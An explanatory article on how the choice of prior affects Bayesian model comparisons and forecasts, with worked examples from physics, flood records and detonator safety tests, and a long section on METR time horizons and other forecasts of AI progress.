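A useful measure of how fragile a model comparison is is how much wider the prior would have to be to cancel the preference for one model. *Dynamic or Systematic?* (2025) examines whether apparent changes in dark energy could come from a bias in the measured brightness of supernovae, and gives the bias a uniform prior from −0.1 to 0.1. One supernova survey on its own slightly favoured including the bias, but a prior 2.14 times as wide would have cancelled that preference. When the analysis added a second type of data, cancelling the preference would have required a prior about 62 times as wide. The first preference is therefore very weak evidence for the bias, while the second would survive any reasonable disagreement about the prior.

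*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations that aim to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, compares several versions of the conversation with a baseline. It checks prior sensitivity by using normal priors with standard deviations of 10, 20 and 40 on the differences. For one version, the Bayes factors for no difference were 4.56, 9.11 and 17.70, respectively. The study concludes that the pattern does not depend on the width of the prior. The direction was the same at all three widths, but the strength of the evidence for no difference roughly doubled each time the width did. For another version, the Bayes factor was only 2.11 at the narrowest width, and the check did not include any narrower priors.

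The effect can also occur in a forecast that has only one model. The BUGS Book describes how an analyst who is unsure between two priors can mix them, and shows that the data update their weights in proportion to each prior's marginal likelihood. Suppose half the weight is on a sceptical prior, normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and half is on a wide prior, included in case the sceptical one is wrong. The data then give an estimate of 5 with a standard error of 1. If the wide prior has a standard deviation of 10, the posterior mean is 4.9. If it has a standard deviation of 1,000, the posterior mean is 3.6, because the extra width lowers the wide prior's marginal likelihood so much that the sceptical prior ends up with more than half the weight.

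### Is the dependence a fault?

Several statisticians regard this behaviour as correct. Jeffreys treated the factor m/s as an allowance for selection. If a model lets the effect lie anywhere in a long range, some value will always fit, so the model should be penalised for that freedom. Physicists call the penalty the Ockham factor, and Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, remarks that its dependence on the prior can surprise people used to estimation, where the influence of the prior usually fades. Robert finds a "deep coherence" in the result, since someone who is completely undecided about the alternative has no grounds to choose it. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) says that Bartlett's result is a paradox only for those who believe a diffuse prior represents a lack of knowledge.

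A uniform prior from −1,000 to 1,000 gives a 99% probability to effects larger than 10 units in either direction. An estimate of 2.5 is strong evidence against that prior, and the Bayes factor reflects this accurately. But this justifies the calculation only if somebody believes the prior, and hardly anyone who sets a limit of 1,000 expects an effect of several hundred units. The resulting model weight should not decide a forecast, because it depends on an assumption that few people hold.

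### Alternatives and their costs

The most direct remedy is an informative prior on the parameter that distinguishes the models. Jeffreys argued that the mere suggestion that a parameter is zero implies "some presumption that it is fairly small". This suggests that such a prior is usually available, but the analyst has to justify its width. Gelman and colleagues warn that anyone who uses marginal likelihoods must be willing to defend every detail of the prior, including details that would be irrelevant to estimation.

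A second group of methods spends some of the data on making the prior. With an improper prior, the marginal likelihood contains an arbitrary constant, so the Bayes factor is undefined. Llorente and colleagues describe how a partial Bayes factor removes it. The analyst updates the improper prior with a small training set, and compares the models on the remaining data. The constant cancels, since

partial Bayes factor = Bayes factor from all the data ÷ Bayes factor from the training set

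An intrinsic Bayes factor averages the result over many possible training sets, and a fractional Bayes factor replaces the training set with the whole likelihood raised to a small power. *Bayesian model selection* (2021) uses intrinsic Bayes factors in the adjustment of fundamental physical constants. With these methods, the analyst doesn't have to guess the size of the effect but must choose the training sets or the power, and averaging over many sets takes more computation.

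The third option is to weight the models by how well they predict data they were not fitted to. These predictions average over the posterior, so they are stable whenever the posterior is. A simple approximation is the Akaike information criterion, which Thorngren and colleagues recommend alongside Bayes factors. It subtracts the number of fitted parameters from each model's highest log-likelihood.

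The next table shows the results of these methods for the estimate of 2.5, assuming it is the mean of 25 measurements and the models start with equal odds.

| Method | Averaged forecast |
|---|---|
| Uniform prior, A = 10 | 1.85 |
| Uniform prior, A = 1,000 | 0.07 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 2.5 | 1.82 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 5 | 1.92 |
| Fractional Bayes factor, power 1/25 | 2.00 |
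| Fractional Bayes factor, power 1/5 | 2.11 |
| Akaike weights | 2.23 |

The reasonable methods disagree by about 20%, which is small beside the gap between the two uniform priors.

Predictive weights also have drawbacks. Llorente and colleagues note that they do not always settle on the true model as data accumulate. If there is no effect, the Akaike criterion still selects the model with an effect about 16% of the time, however large the sample. Gelman and colleagues add that predictive comparisons are robust only when there are enough data to outweigh the details of the prior. Held-out data also test only the kind of prediction they contain, which is a serious limitation when models match closely on past data but diverge later, as competing growth curves for AI progress can.

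### Putting the weights in the check

A sensitivity check on an averaged forecast must include the model weights. None of the distances between posteriors described earlier would show the change in the first table if the analyst applied them to the effect within its own model. For each alternative prior, the analyst should report each model's forecast and weight, along with the averaged forecast. The analyst should first vary the priors on parameters that appear in some models but not others.

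*Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) notes that repeating a model comparison under many priors can take too much computation to be practical for complex models. If a wider prior leaves the posterior unchanged, the analyst can instead work out the new model weights by hand, because making the prior k times as wide divides the marginal likelihood by about k for each parameter affected. The same calculation gives the width at which the models tie, A = 28.5 in the worked example. The analyst can then ask whether an effect of that size is believable.

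The report should also state the exact priors behind each marginal likelihood. Thorngren and colleagues point out that nested sampling, a common way to compute marginal likelihoods, converges faster with narrower priors. Researchers may therefore narrow a prior to save time, see that the posterior is the same, and report the original prior. Narrowing a prior to a tenth of its width without changing the posterior would multiply that model's odds by ten.

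## Do priors change forecasts of AI progress?

Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate a growth curve from a few years of measurements. As with the kiosk's forecast for a 30-degree day, a small difference in slope becomes a large difference in the forecast. The best-known measurements come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do.

### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them. AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

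METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no usable times, an expert estimates the length. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β (beta) is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, the 50% and 80% horizons were about 12 hours and 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date, and the slope of that line gives the doubling time.

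### A penalty is a prior

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit did not maximise the likelihood alone. It maximised

10 × log-likelihood − β²

Software often includes such a penalty to keep coefficients from becoming too large. A normal prior on β with mean 0 and variance v adds −β²/(2v) to the log-likelihood. Dividing METR's expression by 10 gives a penalty of β²/10, so v is 5. Maximising the penalised likelihood finds the peak of the posterior under that prior.

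The prior's standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2, is large compared with a slope of 0.6, but it does not show on its own how strong the prior is. METR gives each task a weight, and halving all the weights would have the same effect as halving the prior's variance. A prior centred on zero also favours curves on which a task's length makes little difference to success.

In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry describes the penalty as a mistake and reports that removing it lowered recent AI models' horizons by up to 20%, and older ones' by less. The penalty inflated these horizons by making the fitted slope, β, too shallow. For example, if the data fix a strong AI model's success rate on one-hour tasks at 80%, its horizon is 4^(1/β) hours, which is 10.1 hours with a slope of 0.6 and 12.4 hours with a slope of 0.55. A slope that is 8% too shallow therefore inflates the horizon by 23%.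 For a weak AI model that completes 20% of one-hour tasks, the same error lowers the horizon from 6.0 to 4.8 minutes.

The mistake matters less for a forecast of the trend. Suppose horizons had doubled six times in two years and reached 12 hours. At that rate they would reach one working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, in 15 months. If the last horizon was really 20% lower and the earliest one was correct, they would take 17 months.

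Barry also penalised the distance between each AI model's slope and the average slope. Stronger penalties improved predictions on held-out groups of tasks, so the best version gave every AI model the same slope. This is complete pooling, as in a hierarchical model with no variation between groups. It is a far stronger prior than the one METR removed, but its centre, the average slope, is sensible.

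### Why the estimates became more sensitive

METR's suite of about 230 tasks has none longer than 30 hours. A strong AI model completes nearly all the short tasks, so only a few long ones help locate the task length at which its success rate falls below half. The rest of the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

Barry demonstrated the problem by editing the record of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The edited record is strictly better, yet the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% later.

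The table compares the effect of the prior with the effects of other choices Barry examined. The last row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Change to the analysis | What changes | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the penalty on the slope | Prior | Up to 20% lower for recent AI models |
| Use another reasonable success curve | Likelihood | Up to 35% lower for recent AI models |
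| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | Data | 10–15% lower for recent AI models |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | Data | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest AI models; anything from 0 to 60% is possible |
| Leave out tasks that are public | Data | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Resample the tasks | Data | 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 |

As Barry concludes, the choice of tasks matters most. Most reasonable alternatives stay within the wide published intervals. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

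METR has since moved to harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that the longest horizon of any public AI model is 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

Estimates of the trend vary less than estimates of individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings. At the current rate, that would shift the date of any milestone by about four months.

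Changing the tasks has a larger effect on the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Over the 3.8 doublings from 12 hours to a working month, that difference adds up to more than four months.

### Four growth curves and one dataset

METR's straight line assumes a constant doubling time. Moss (2026) tested that assumption in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, using a Bayesian model that estimates the AI models' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the growth curve together. In the model, a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it, and also varies randomly from task to task. Moss fitted four curves for ability growth: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-shaped curve that levels off.

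The four fitted the data about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out data differed by at most about six points, so, as with the model weights in the previous section, the data do little to settle how much each curve should count in an average. Their forecasts for the date at which the 50% horizon passes two milestones are far apart:

| Growth curve | One month: mean | 125 years: mean | 125 years: 95% interval |
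|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never | – |

Moss uses 125 years because a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ties that horizon to AI that could automate coding.

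The priors are in the published code but are not listed in the post. Moss writes that the coding assistants Codex and Claude Code chose them and that they seem reasonable. Moss did no prior sensitivity analysis and did not expect it to matter much, because "we have a lot of data".

That is a good argument for the task difficulties, which thousands of attempts help determine. It is weaker for the growth curve, which depends on the abilities of at most a couple of dozen AI models. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the posterior for that date hardly moved from its prior. A forecast from that curve would largely repeat the prior, however many attempts the dataset contained.

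In the comments, a METR researcher pointed out that METR has data back to 2019, and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. Moss then refitted the curves to all the data, and the scores differed by at most about three points. However, the older AI models add a kink to the trend that no single smooth curve fits well.

The 80% horizon depends on how much difficulty varies between tasks of the same length. Moss estimated that one standard deviation of this variation is equivalent to making a task 4.7 times as long. METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss got 21 minutes for a task of typical difficulty but 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen one.

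A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar Bayesian model had given 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, not many times shorter. The results probably differ because Moss used one spread for all tasks, which mixes real variation in difficulty with errors in the experts' estimates of human times. Here again, the results of a hierarchical model are sensitive to the spread. The public data give only one human time per task, and Moss conceded that a model of the errors in those times would be "very prior-driven", but said that estimates of the 80% horizon already were.

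### Separating the curve from the prior

An analyst can separate sensitivity to the prior from sensitivity to the choice of curve by refitting one curve under several priors, then fitting several curves under priors that are as similar as possible. Moss compared curves in this way but did not refit any one curve under several priors.

The choice of prior and the choice of curve are not fully separate. A straight line is a quadratic with its curvature fixed at zero, which is equivalent to a prior with all its probability on that value. The power law becomes a straight line when its exponent is 1, so the prior on the exponent partly determines the shape of the curve. Moss's posterior put the exponent above 1, which means accelerating growth. The latest measurements also suggest acceleration. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach one month around September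 2027, a year before the mean date from Moss's straight line, though METR's new tasks are not the ones Moss used.

The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa observed that there is little data on this parameter, and that changing it can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. A sensitivity check on that forecast therefore needs to vary this parameter first.

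### A ceiling set by a weakly informative prior

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data supported a coming plateau equally well. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons by least squares, without a prior, and found that growth had passed its steepest point in June 2025. This result comes from the choice of curve and the fitting method. Because they fitted the horizons themselves rather than their logarithms, the few longest horizons had most of the influence.

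Their main model multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for basic ability and one for the gains from training AI to reason. It has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 on every parameter, which they call weakly informative. The highest horizon the model can ever reach is

γ₁ × (1 + γ₂)

where γ₁ and γ₂ (gamma) are two of those parameters, both restricted to positive values. The errors that Ge and colleagues report make sense only if they measured horizons in minutes. If the fitted model used the same unit, its prior gave a probability of about 1 in 4,000 to a ceiling above 12 hours, and about 1 in 40 million to one above 27 hours.

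Early data barely constrain such a ceiling, so this prior could have strongly affected the forecast. Ge and colleagues don't report fitting the model with a wider prior. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours in the same month as their paper, and other AI models have since reached 27 hours. Their curve was expected to diverge from METR's exponential in about July 2026, and measurements since then show no plateau.

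### Is human time a good ruler?

The growth curves all assume that a tenfold increase in task length means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this in October with 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that can only rise, and fitted it by maximum likelihood, so there was no prior to vary.

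The fitted curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. An increase in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The new estimates predicted left-out tasks better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. They differ most from METR's estimates for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The estimates for the strongest AI models hardly changed.

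That is reassuring about current horizons but not about extrapolation, because nobody knows whether the relation stays straight for tasks longer than 30 hours. If it flattens again there, horizons will rise quickly with little change in ability, and if it steepens, they will stall.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts by the same AI model at the same task agree more often than independent attempts would. In their data, 83% of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected under independence. Eight identical results may therefore contain little more information than one. A Bayesian model that treats repeated attempts as independent gives the data too much weight, so a sensitivity check on it will understate the influence of the prior.

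### Semi-informative priors

Before such measurements existed, some forecasters tried to predict as much as they could from a prior alone. In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked what someone should believe about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive if they knew only how long people had been trying to build it and how much effort they had put in. AGI here means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person.

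The method treats AI development as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. In its simplest version, one trial is one calendar year, starting from the field's founding workshop in 1956. The prior on the chance of success is beta(1, 1/p − 1), where p is the probability of success on the first trial. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

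m ÷ (1/p − 1 + n + m)

Setting p to ½ gives Laplace's uniform prior. Davidson rejected it because it implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson instead chose p from how often comparable efforts succeed, such as work toward ambitious technical goals and attempts to prove famous mathematical conjectures. For yearly trials, the plausible range was roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300. The prior is called "semi-informative" because it uses a little outside evidence.

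The table applies the formula, assuming no success by the end of 2020.

| First-trial probability p | Chance within the first ten years | Chance by 2036, counting from 1956 | Chance by 2036, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 20% | 43% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The forecast is sensitive to the prior because the data contain no successes, as with the empty flood record. Raising p tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, multiplies the forecast by six. The prior's shape matters less. With p kept at 1 in 300, the forecast is 3.6% under beta(0.5, 149.5) and 4.7% under beta(2, 598), instead of 4.2%.

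A common objection is that "the first trial" has no clear meaning, because nobody can say when the attempt to build AGI began or what counts as one trial. The starting date is a serious problem only for Laplace's prior, as the last two columns show. The length of a trial is harder to deal with. If an analyst switches from years to months and keeps p at 1 in 300, the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 15%. Reducing p to 1 in 3,600 restores the original forecast, so a value of p is meaningful only for a given trial length.

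Even a careful conversion fails when research effort grows. Suppose a trial is a fixed amount of research, equal to the average year's work before 2021, and the next 16 years contain as much research as all the years before. Those 16 years then contain 64 trials instead of 16, and the forecast is 15%. Davidson considered trials based on calendar years, research effort and computing power, and averaged over them. The central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

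These figures are now of historical interest, because the method deliberately ignored what AI systems could do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes how forecasts by several methods have since moved from the middle of the century towards the near term. Forecasts also depend on how the milestone is defined, which changing the prior would not reveal. In one large survey of experts cited in the review, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

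### Rankings from pairwise comparisons

Priors have much less influence on another common measure of AI progress, in which people choose the better of two AI models' outputs. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives each AI model a positive skill λ. Each rater guesses at random with some probability, and otherwise prefers model 1 to model 2 with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). The skills have a gamma(a, b) prior and the raters' reliabilities have a beta prior, and the paper tests sensitivity to both.

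The formulas show why the gamma prior can hardly matter when there are many comparisons. For two AI models and perfectly reliable raters, the estimated chance that the first one wins is

(w₁ + a − 1) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + 2a − 2)

where w₁ and w₂ are the numbers of wins. With 60 wins to 40, the estimate is 60.0% when a is 1, 59.8% when a is 2, and 58.3% when a is 11. One of the paper's datasets has more than 100,000 comparisons, which would make these differences far smaller. The prior matters more for an AI model with no wins. If a is below 1, the formula then gives a negative probability, so a gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior would break the method. The beta prior can also matter for a rater who has judged only a few pairs.

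The rate b does not appear in the formula because it affects only the common scale of the skills, and multiplying every skill by the same number leaves every chance of winning unchanged. This holds for any number of AI models. The ranking would therefore stay the same even if an analyst varied b by a factor of a million, so that part of the grid cannot test whether the ranking is sensitive to the prior.

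## What does passing the check show, and what should follow a failure?

A pass means little unless readers know which settings the analyst varied, because some, such as the rate in the ranking model, cannot affect the forecast. At most, a pass shows that, with the same data and likelihood, none of the priors tried would have given a materially different forecast. People whose opinions fall within the range of those priors can stop arguing about the prior. The forecast can still be wrong for reasons that refitting with another prior cannot reveal.

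### Every alternative can share one fault

The claim that beautiful parents have more daughters would have passed an ordinary check. *Of beauty, sex, and power* (Gelman, 2013) reports that, in the survey data behind the claim, 56% of the children of the most attractive respondents were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. The table applies five normal priors, all centred on zero, to this 8-point difference, which has a standard error of 3.3.

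| Prior standard deviation (points) | Chance that attractive parents have more girls | Chance that the difference exceeds 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 97.6% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 53% | under 0.1% |

An analyst who tried only the first three priors would have varied the width a hundredfold and found the claim solid. Changing the scale would not have altered that conclusion either. Gelman and colleagues note that a prior uniform on the log odds gives essentially the same posterior, because the proportions are so far from 0 and 1.

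All the wide priors assume that large differences are common, but demographic records contradict this. In the United States, the proportion of girls differs by about half a percentage point between white and black births, and differences by mother's age or season of birth are similar or smaller. Parental attractiveness, which an interviewer rated once, is unlikely to matter more.

James Berger, a leading defender of priors chosen by formal rules, complains in a 2006 *Rejoinder* to critics that analysts who use casual vague priors often do vary them, but that the variation is "of an irrelevant sort". In a 2011 blog post, *JIM BERGER ON JIM BERGER!*, he adds that if a constant prior over the whole range is bad, a constant prior over a large bounded part of it is bad too. Senn makes the same kind of objection to the 13 vague priors on the spread between groups.

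### The fault can lie in the likelihood

Picard and Vander Wiel (2017), in *Accommodating Uncertainty in Prior Distributions*, analysed 25 tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which a 2.5 kg anvil fell onto a detonator from heights between 45 and 90 cm. The safety requirement was that a fall from 5 cm should have less than a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the detonator. Testing that directly would take too many drops, so they fitted a curve relating height to the chance of detonation and extrapolated it to lower heights.

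With a probit curve, which uses the normal distribution, 16 different priors gave probabilities between 0.30 and 0.65 that the detonator met the requirement. With a Weibull curve, the same 16 prior opinions gave 0.01 to 0.07, even though the two curves are practically indistinguishable between 45 and 90 cm. An analyst who had fitted only the Weibull curve would have found at least a 93% probability, under every prior, that the detonator failed the requirement, and might well have called the conclusion robust.

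A prior sensitivity check can also miss a wrong assumption about how observations relate to each other. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) tests a model of yes-or-no data that wrongly treats the outcomes as independent. Under both a uniform and a Jeffreys prior, the tests found no problem with the prior but did find evidence against independence. Comparing the two posteriors would not have shown either result.

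The usual tool for faults of this kind is a posterior predictive check, which compares datasets simulated from the fitted model with the real one. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) recommends it because it tests the prior and the likelihood together. But it only works where there are data to compare, so it could hardly separate the two detonator curves, which agree at every height tested. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) also warns that a wrong model can pass by overfitting the observed values, and concludes that analysts often need more data to check a model properly.

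### Priors chosen after the results

Gelman and colleagues describe a study that gives an estimate of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2. A researcher who finds 0.3 sensible might centre the prior on it. If that prior also has a standard deviation of 0.2, the probability of a positive effect rises from 93% to 98%, although the researcher has no new information. A researcher who finds 0.3 too large might centre the prior on −0.3, and the probability falls to 50%.

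Tests for conflict between prior and data do not detect the first of these moves. In Penn's invented cancer trial, 45% of the patients respond, and the enthusiastic prior has a mean of exactly 45%. Penn reports a conflict p-value of 1 for this prior, which is the best possible score, but a prior copied from the data would score just as well.

Gelman and colleagues allow analysts to leave some choices until after they see the data, because careful work on a prior can be wasted when the data are decisive, and because data sometimes reveal that the original model was too narrow. But anyone who sets an informative prior late must justify it without referring to the data at hand. The same condition should apply to the alternative priors in a sensitivity check, since an analyst who already knows which prior reverses the conclusion can leave it out.

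### Simulating data from the prior

A prior predictive check can expose an absurd prior before there are any data to fit. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) sets out a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose a summary of the data that people in the field can judge, and decide which values would be hard to believe.
2. Draw one value of each unknown quantity from its prior.
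3. Use the likelihood to simulate a dataset from those values.
4. Calculate the summary, and repeat from step 2 many times.
5. Compare the simulated summaries with the limits from step 1. If too many fall outside, reconsider the prior or the model.

Suppose the summary is the number of floods in a 50-year record. Hydrologists who know similar rivers say that more than 50 floods would be unbelievable, and that a record with none is possible but far from certain. Under a gamma(a, b) prior on the yearly rate, the chance of a record with no floods is (b/(b + 50))^a. The table gives exact probabilities, which the proportions in a long simulation would approach.

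| Prior | No floods | 1 to 50 floods | More than 50 floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| gamma(0.001, 0.001) | 98.9% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| gamma(1, 1) | 2% | 62% | 36% |
| gamma(1, 10) | 17% | 83% | under 0.01% |

Out of 1,000 records simulated from gamma(0.001, 0.001), about 989 would contain no floods and about two would contain more than 5,000. Only four or five would look like the history of a real river. Gamma(1, 1) is much better, but more than a third of its records would still average over one flood a year.

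If the real record contains 20 floods, refitting will not reveal any of this, because the first two priors give almost the same forecast. The analyst would then be relying on the luck of having an informative record, because the same two priors give very different forecasts when the record is empty.

A prior can pass a prior predictive check and still influence the forecast. After 20 floods in 50 years, a gamma(1, 10) prior lowers the forecast probability of a flood next year from 0.327 to 0.293, because it acts like an extra decade with only one flood. The check therefore does not replace refitting the model with other priors. Nor does a failed check prove that a forecast is wrong, since a very wide prior on a log odds ratio fails badly and usually does no harm.

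In larger models, simulation also shows what several priors imply together. Suppose a model uses 20 yes-or-no characteristics, each coded +1 or −1, to predict whether a patient will recover, and every coefficient has a standard normal prior. Each prior looks modest on its own, but the 20 terms add up to a log odds with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. About half of simulated patients therefore have a chance of recovery below 5% or above 95%, although few diseases are that predictable.

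Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017), in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, found a more extreme case. They estimated fine-particle pollution around the world from satellite data, calibrated against 2,980 ground monitors. Their model uses the logarithm of the concentration, and they tried normal priors with variance 100 on the intercept and slope, a type that some analysts recommend as vague. An intercept two standard deviations above zero multiplies every concentration by 485 million, and the simulated data were impossible.

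The satellite estimates are reasonably accurate, so Gabry and colleagues centred the prior for the intercept on 0 and the prior for the slope on 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The new priors still occasionally produced very high values, above 22,000 micrograms per cubic metre. Gabry and colleagues accept this because they define a weakly informative prior as one that should allow extreme but plausible datasets and exclude only completely implausible ones.

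The strength of the check depends on where its limits come from. *Priors*, a chapter of statistics course notes, treats simulations of more than 200 daily users at a bike-share station as implausible, partly because the busiest day in the data had 68. Using the data to set the limit weakens the check, so the station's 20 docks, which the chapter also mentions, are a better basis. The check cannot be run on improper priors, because it is impossible to draw values from them.

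### Why a failed check is welcome

The BUGS Book advises that when changing the prior changes the forecast, "this finding should be welcomed". The analyst then has to think properly about the prior and justify it. The book adds that if the form of a vague prior matters, the data are probably too few to support a conclusion on their own, and the analyst should not have been trying to be non-informative. This is sound advice, because the forecast already depended on the prior before the check.

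There are several ways to respond, and statisticians disagree about them partly because they disagree about what a prior is for.

### Collecting more data

More data would settle many failed checks, but the forecast may be due before the data arrive, and the amount needed can itself depend on a prior. The BUGS Book describes a planned trial that needs 84 patients per group to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 5 units, if the effect and the variation between patients are treated as known. When the book instead allows the effect to be 5 give or take 2, and treats the estimate of the variation as based on 40 earlier observations, the required number per group has a median of 88 and a 95% interval from 25 to 1,487.

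After a failed check, more observations of the same kind may not help. Extra patients at the same ten hospitals barely help to predict an eleventh, and extra anvil drops from 45 to 90 cm would do little to separate the two detonator curves. But the failure shows what to measure. If the forecast changes with the prior on the spread between hospitals, the analyst should recruit more hospitals.

### Using a weakly informative prior

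Gelman and colleagues judge a prior by the data it would generate, and prefer one that gives little weight to parameter values that would generate strange data. For the sex ratio, they suggest a prior standard deviation of 0.5 points, which allows a difference of half a point to a point. With that prior, the estimate is 0.2 points, give or take 0.5.

In *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) suggest finding a realistic scale by imagining the distribution of effects across people before guessing the average. If a treatment lowers a symptom score by 10 points in a fifth of patients and does nothing for the rest, the average effect is only 2 points.

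Berger objects that the label covers terrible priors as well as good ones. In the *Rejoinder*, Berger accuses some analysts of pretending to be subjectivists to hide that they do not know which vague priors work. The accusation fits someone who puts a uniform prior on a huge range and calls it weakly informative. It fits the prior of 0.5 points much less well, since that prior rests on birth records that a critic can inspect. Prior predictive simulation also helps to separate the two cases.

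A second difficulty is that the analyst still has to choose the prior's width and shape. Gelman and colleagues say they have no good recommendation for how heavy the tails of a prior on a spread should be. In the sex-ratio example, the survey is so small that the prior has 98% of the weight.

### Asking an expert

An expert's prior uses more existing knowledge. For the GREAT trial of a heart-attack drug, a senior cardiologist thought that a 15–20% reduction in deaths was highly plausible, and that no benefit or a 40% reduction was unlikely. The BUGS Book represents this opinion as a normal prior on the log odds ratio, with mean −0.26 and standard deviation 0.13. With this prior, the estimated reduction in the odds of death is 27% (95% interval 7% to 43%), compared with 53% under a vague prior.

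Kadane (2006), in *Is “Objective Bayesian Analysis” objective, Bayesian, or wise?*, defends this approach as the candid one, because an analyst who admits that a model is personal has to persuade readers that its assumptions are reasonable. Berger replies that such persuasion rarely happens, because a published paper has no room for the long discussions that produced the prior.

Experts are also overconfident. In *The case for objective Bayesian analysis*, Berger (2006) recalls an analysis of vehicle fuel efficiency with about 3,000 unknown quantities. Statistically trained engineers supplied priors for the quantities that had no data, and at first these priors were so narrow that those from different engineers almost never overlapped.

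Analysts can compensate by widening the prior. The BUGS Book describes a method that keeps the prior's centre but divides its weight by a chosen factor. Giving the cardiologist's opinion a quarter of its original weight doubles the prior's standard deviation to 0.26, and the estimated reduction becomes 35%. The factor is arbitrary, but a reader can see it and try another.

Another remedy is to report several opinions together. Penn's software presents enthusiastic, sceptical and pooled priors side by side, a common practice in drug regulation. Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, argues that every Bayesian analysis is subjective and that analysts should judge any prior partly by calibration, meaning that events with a forecast probability of 70% should happen about 70% of the time. That test works well for weather forecasts but is little use for a forecast that nobody will repeat.

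### Keeping a prior chosen by formal rule

José Bernardo proposed the reference prior in 1979. The rule imagines repeating the experiment indefinitely and asks how much the results would be expected to change the analyst's distribution. For k repetitions, the expected change is

average over possible data of ∫ p(θ | data) ln[p(θ | data) ÷ p(θ)] dθ

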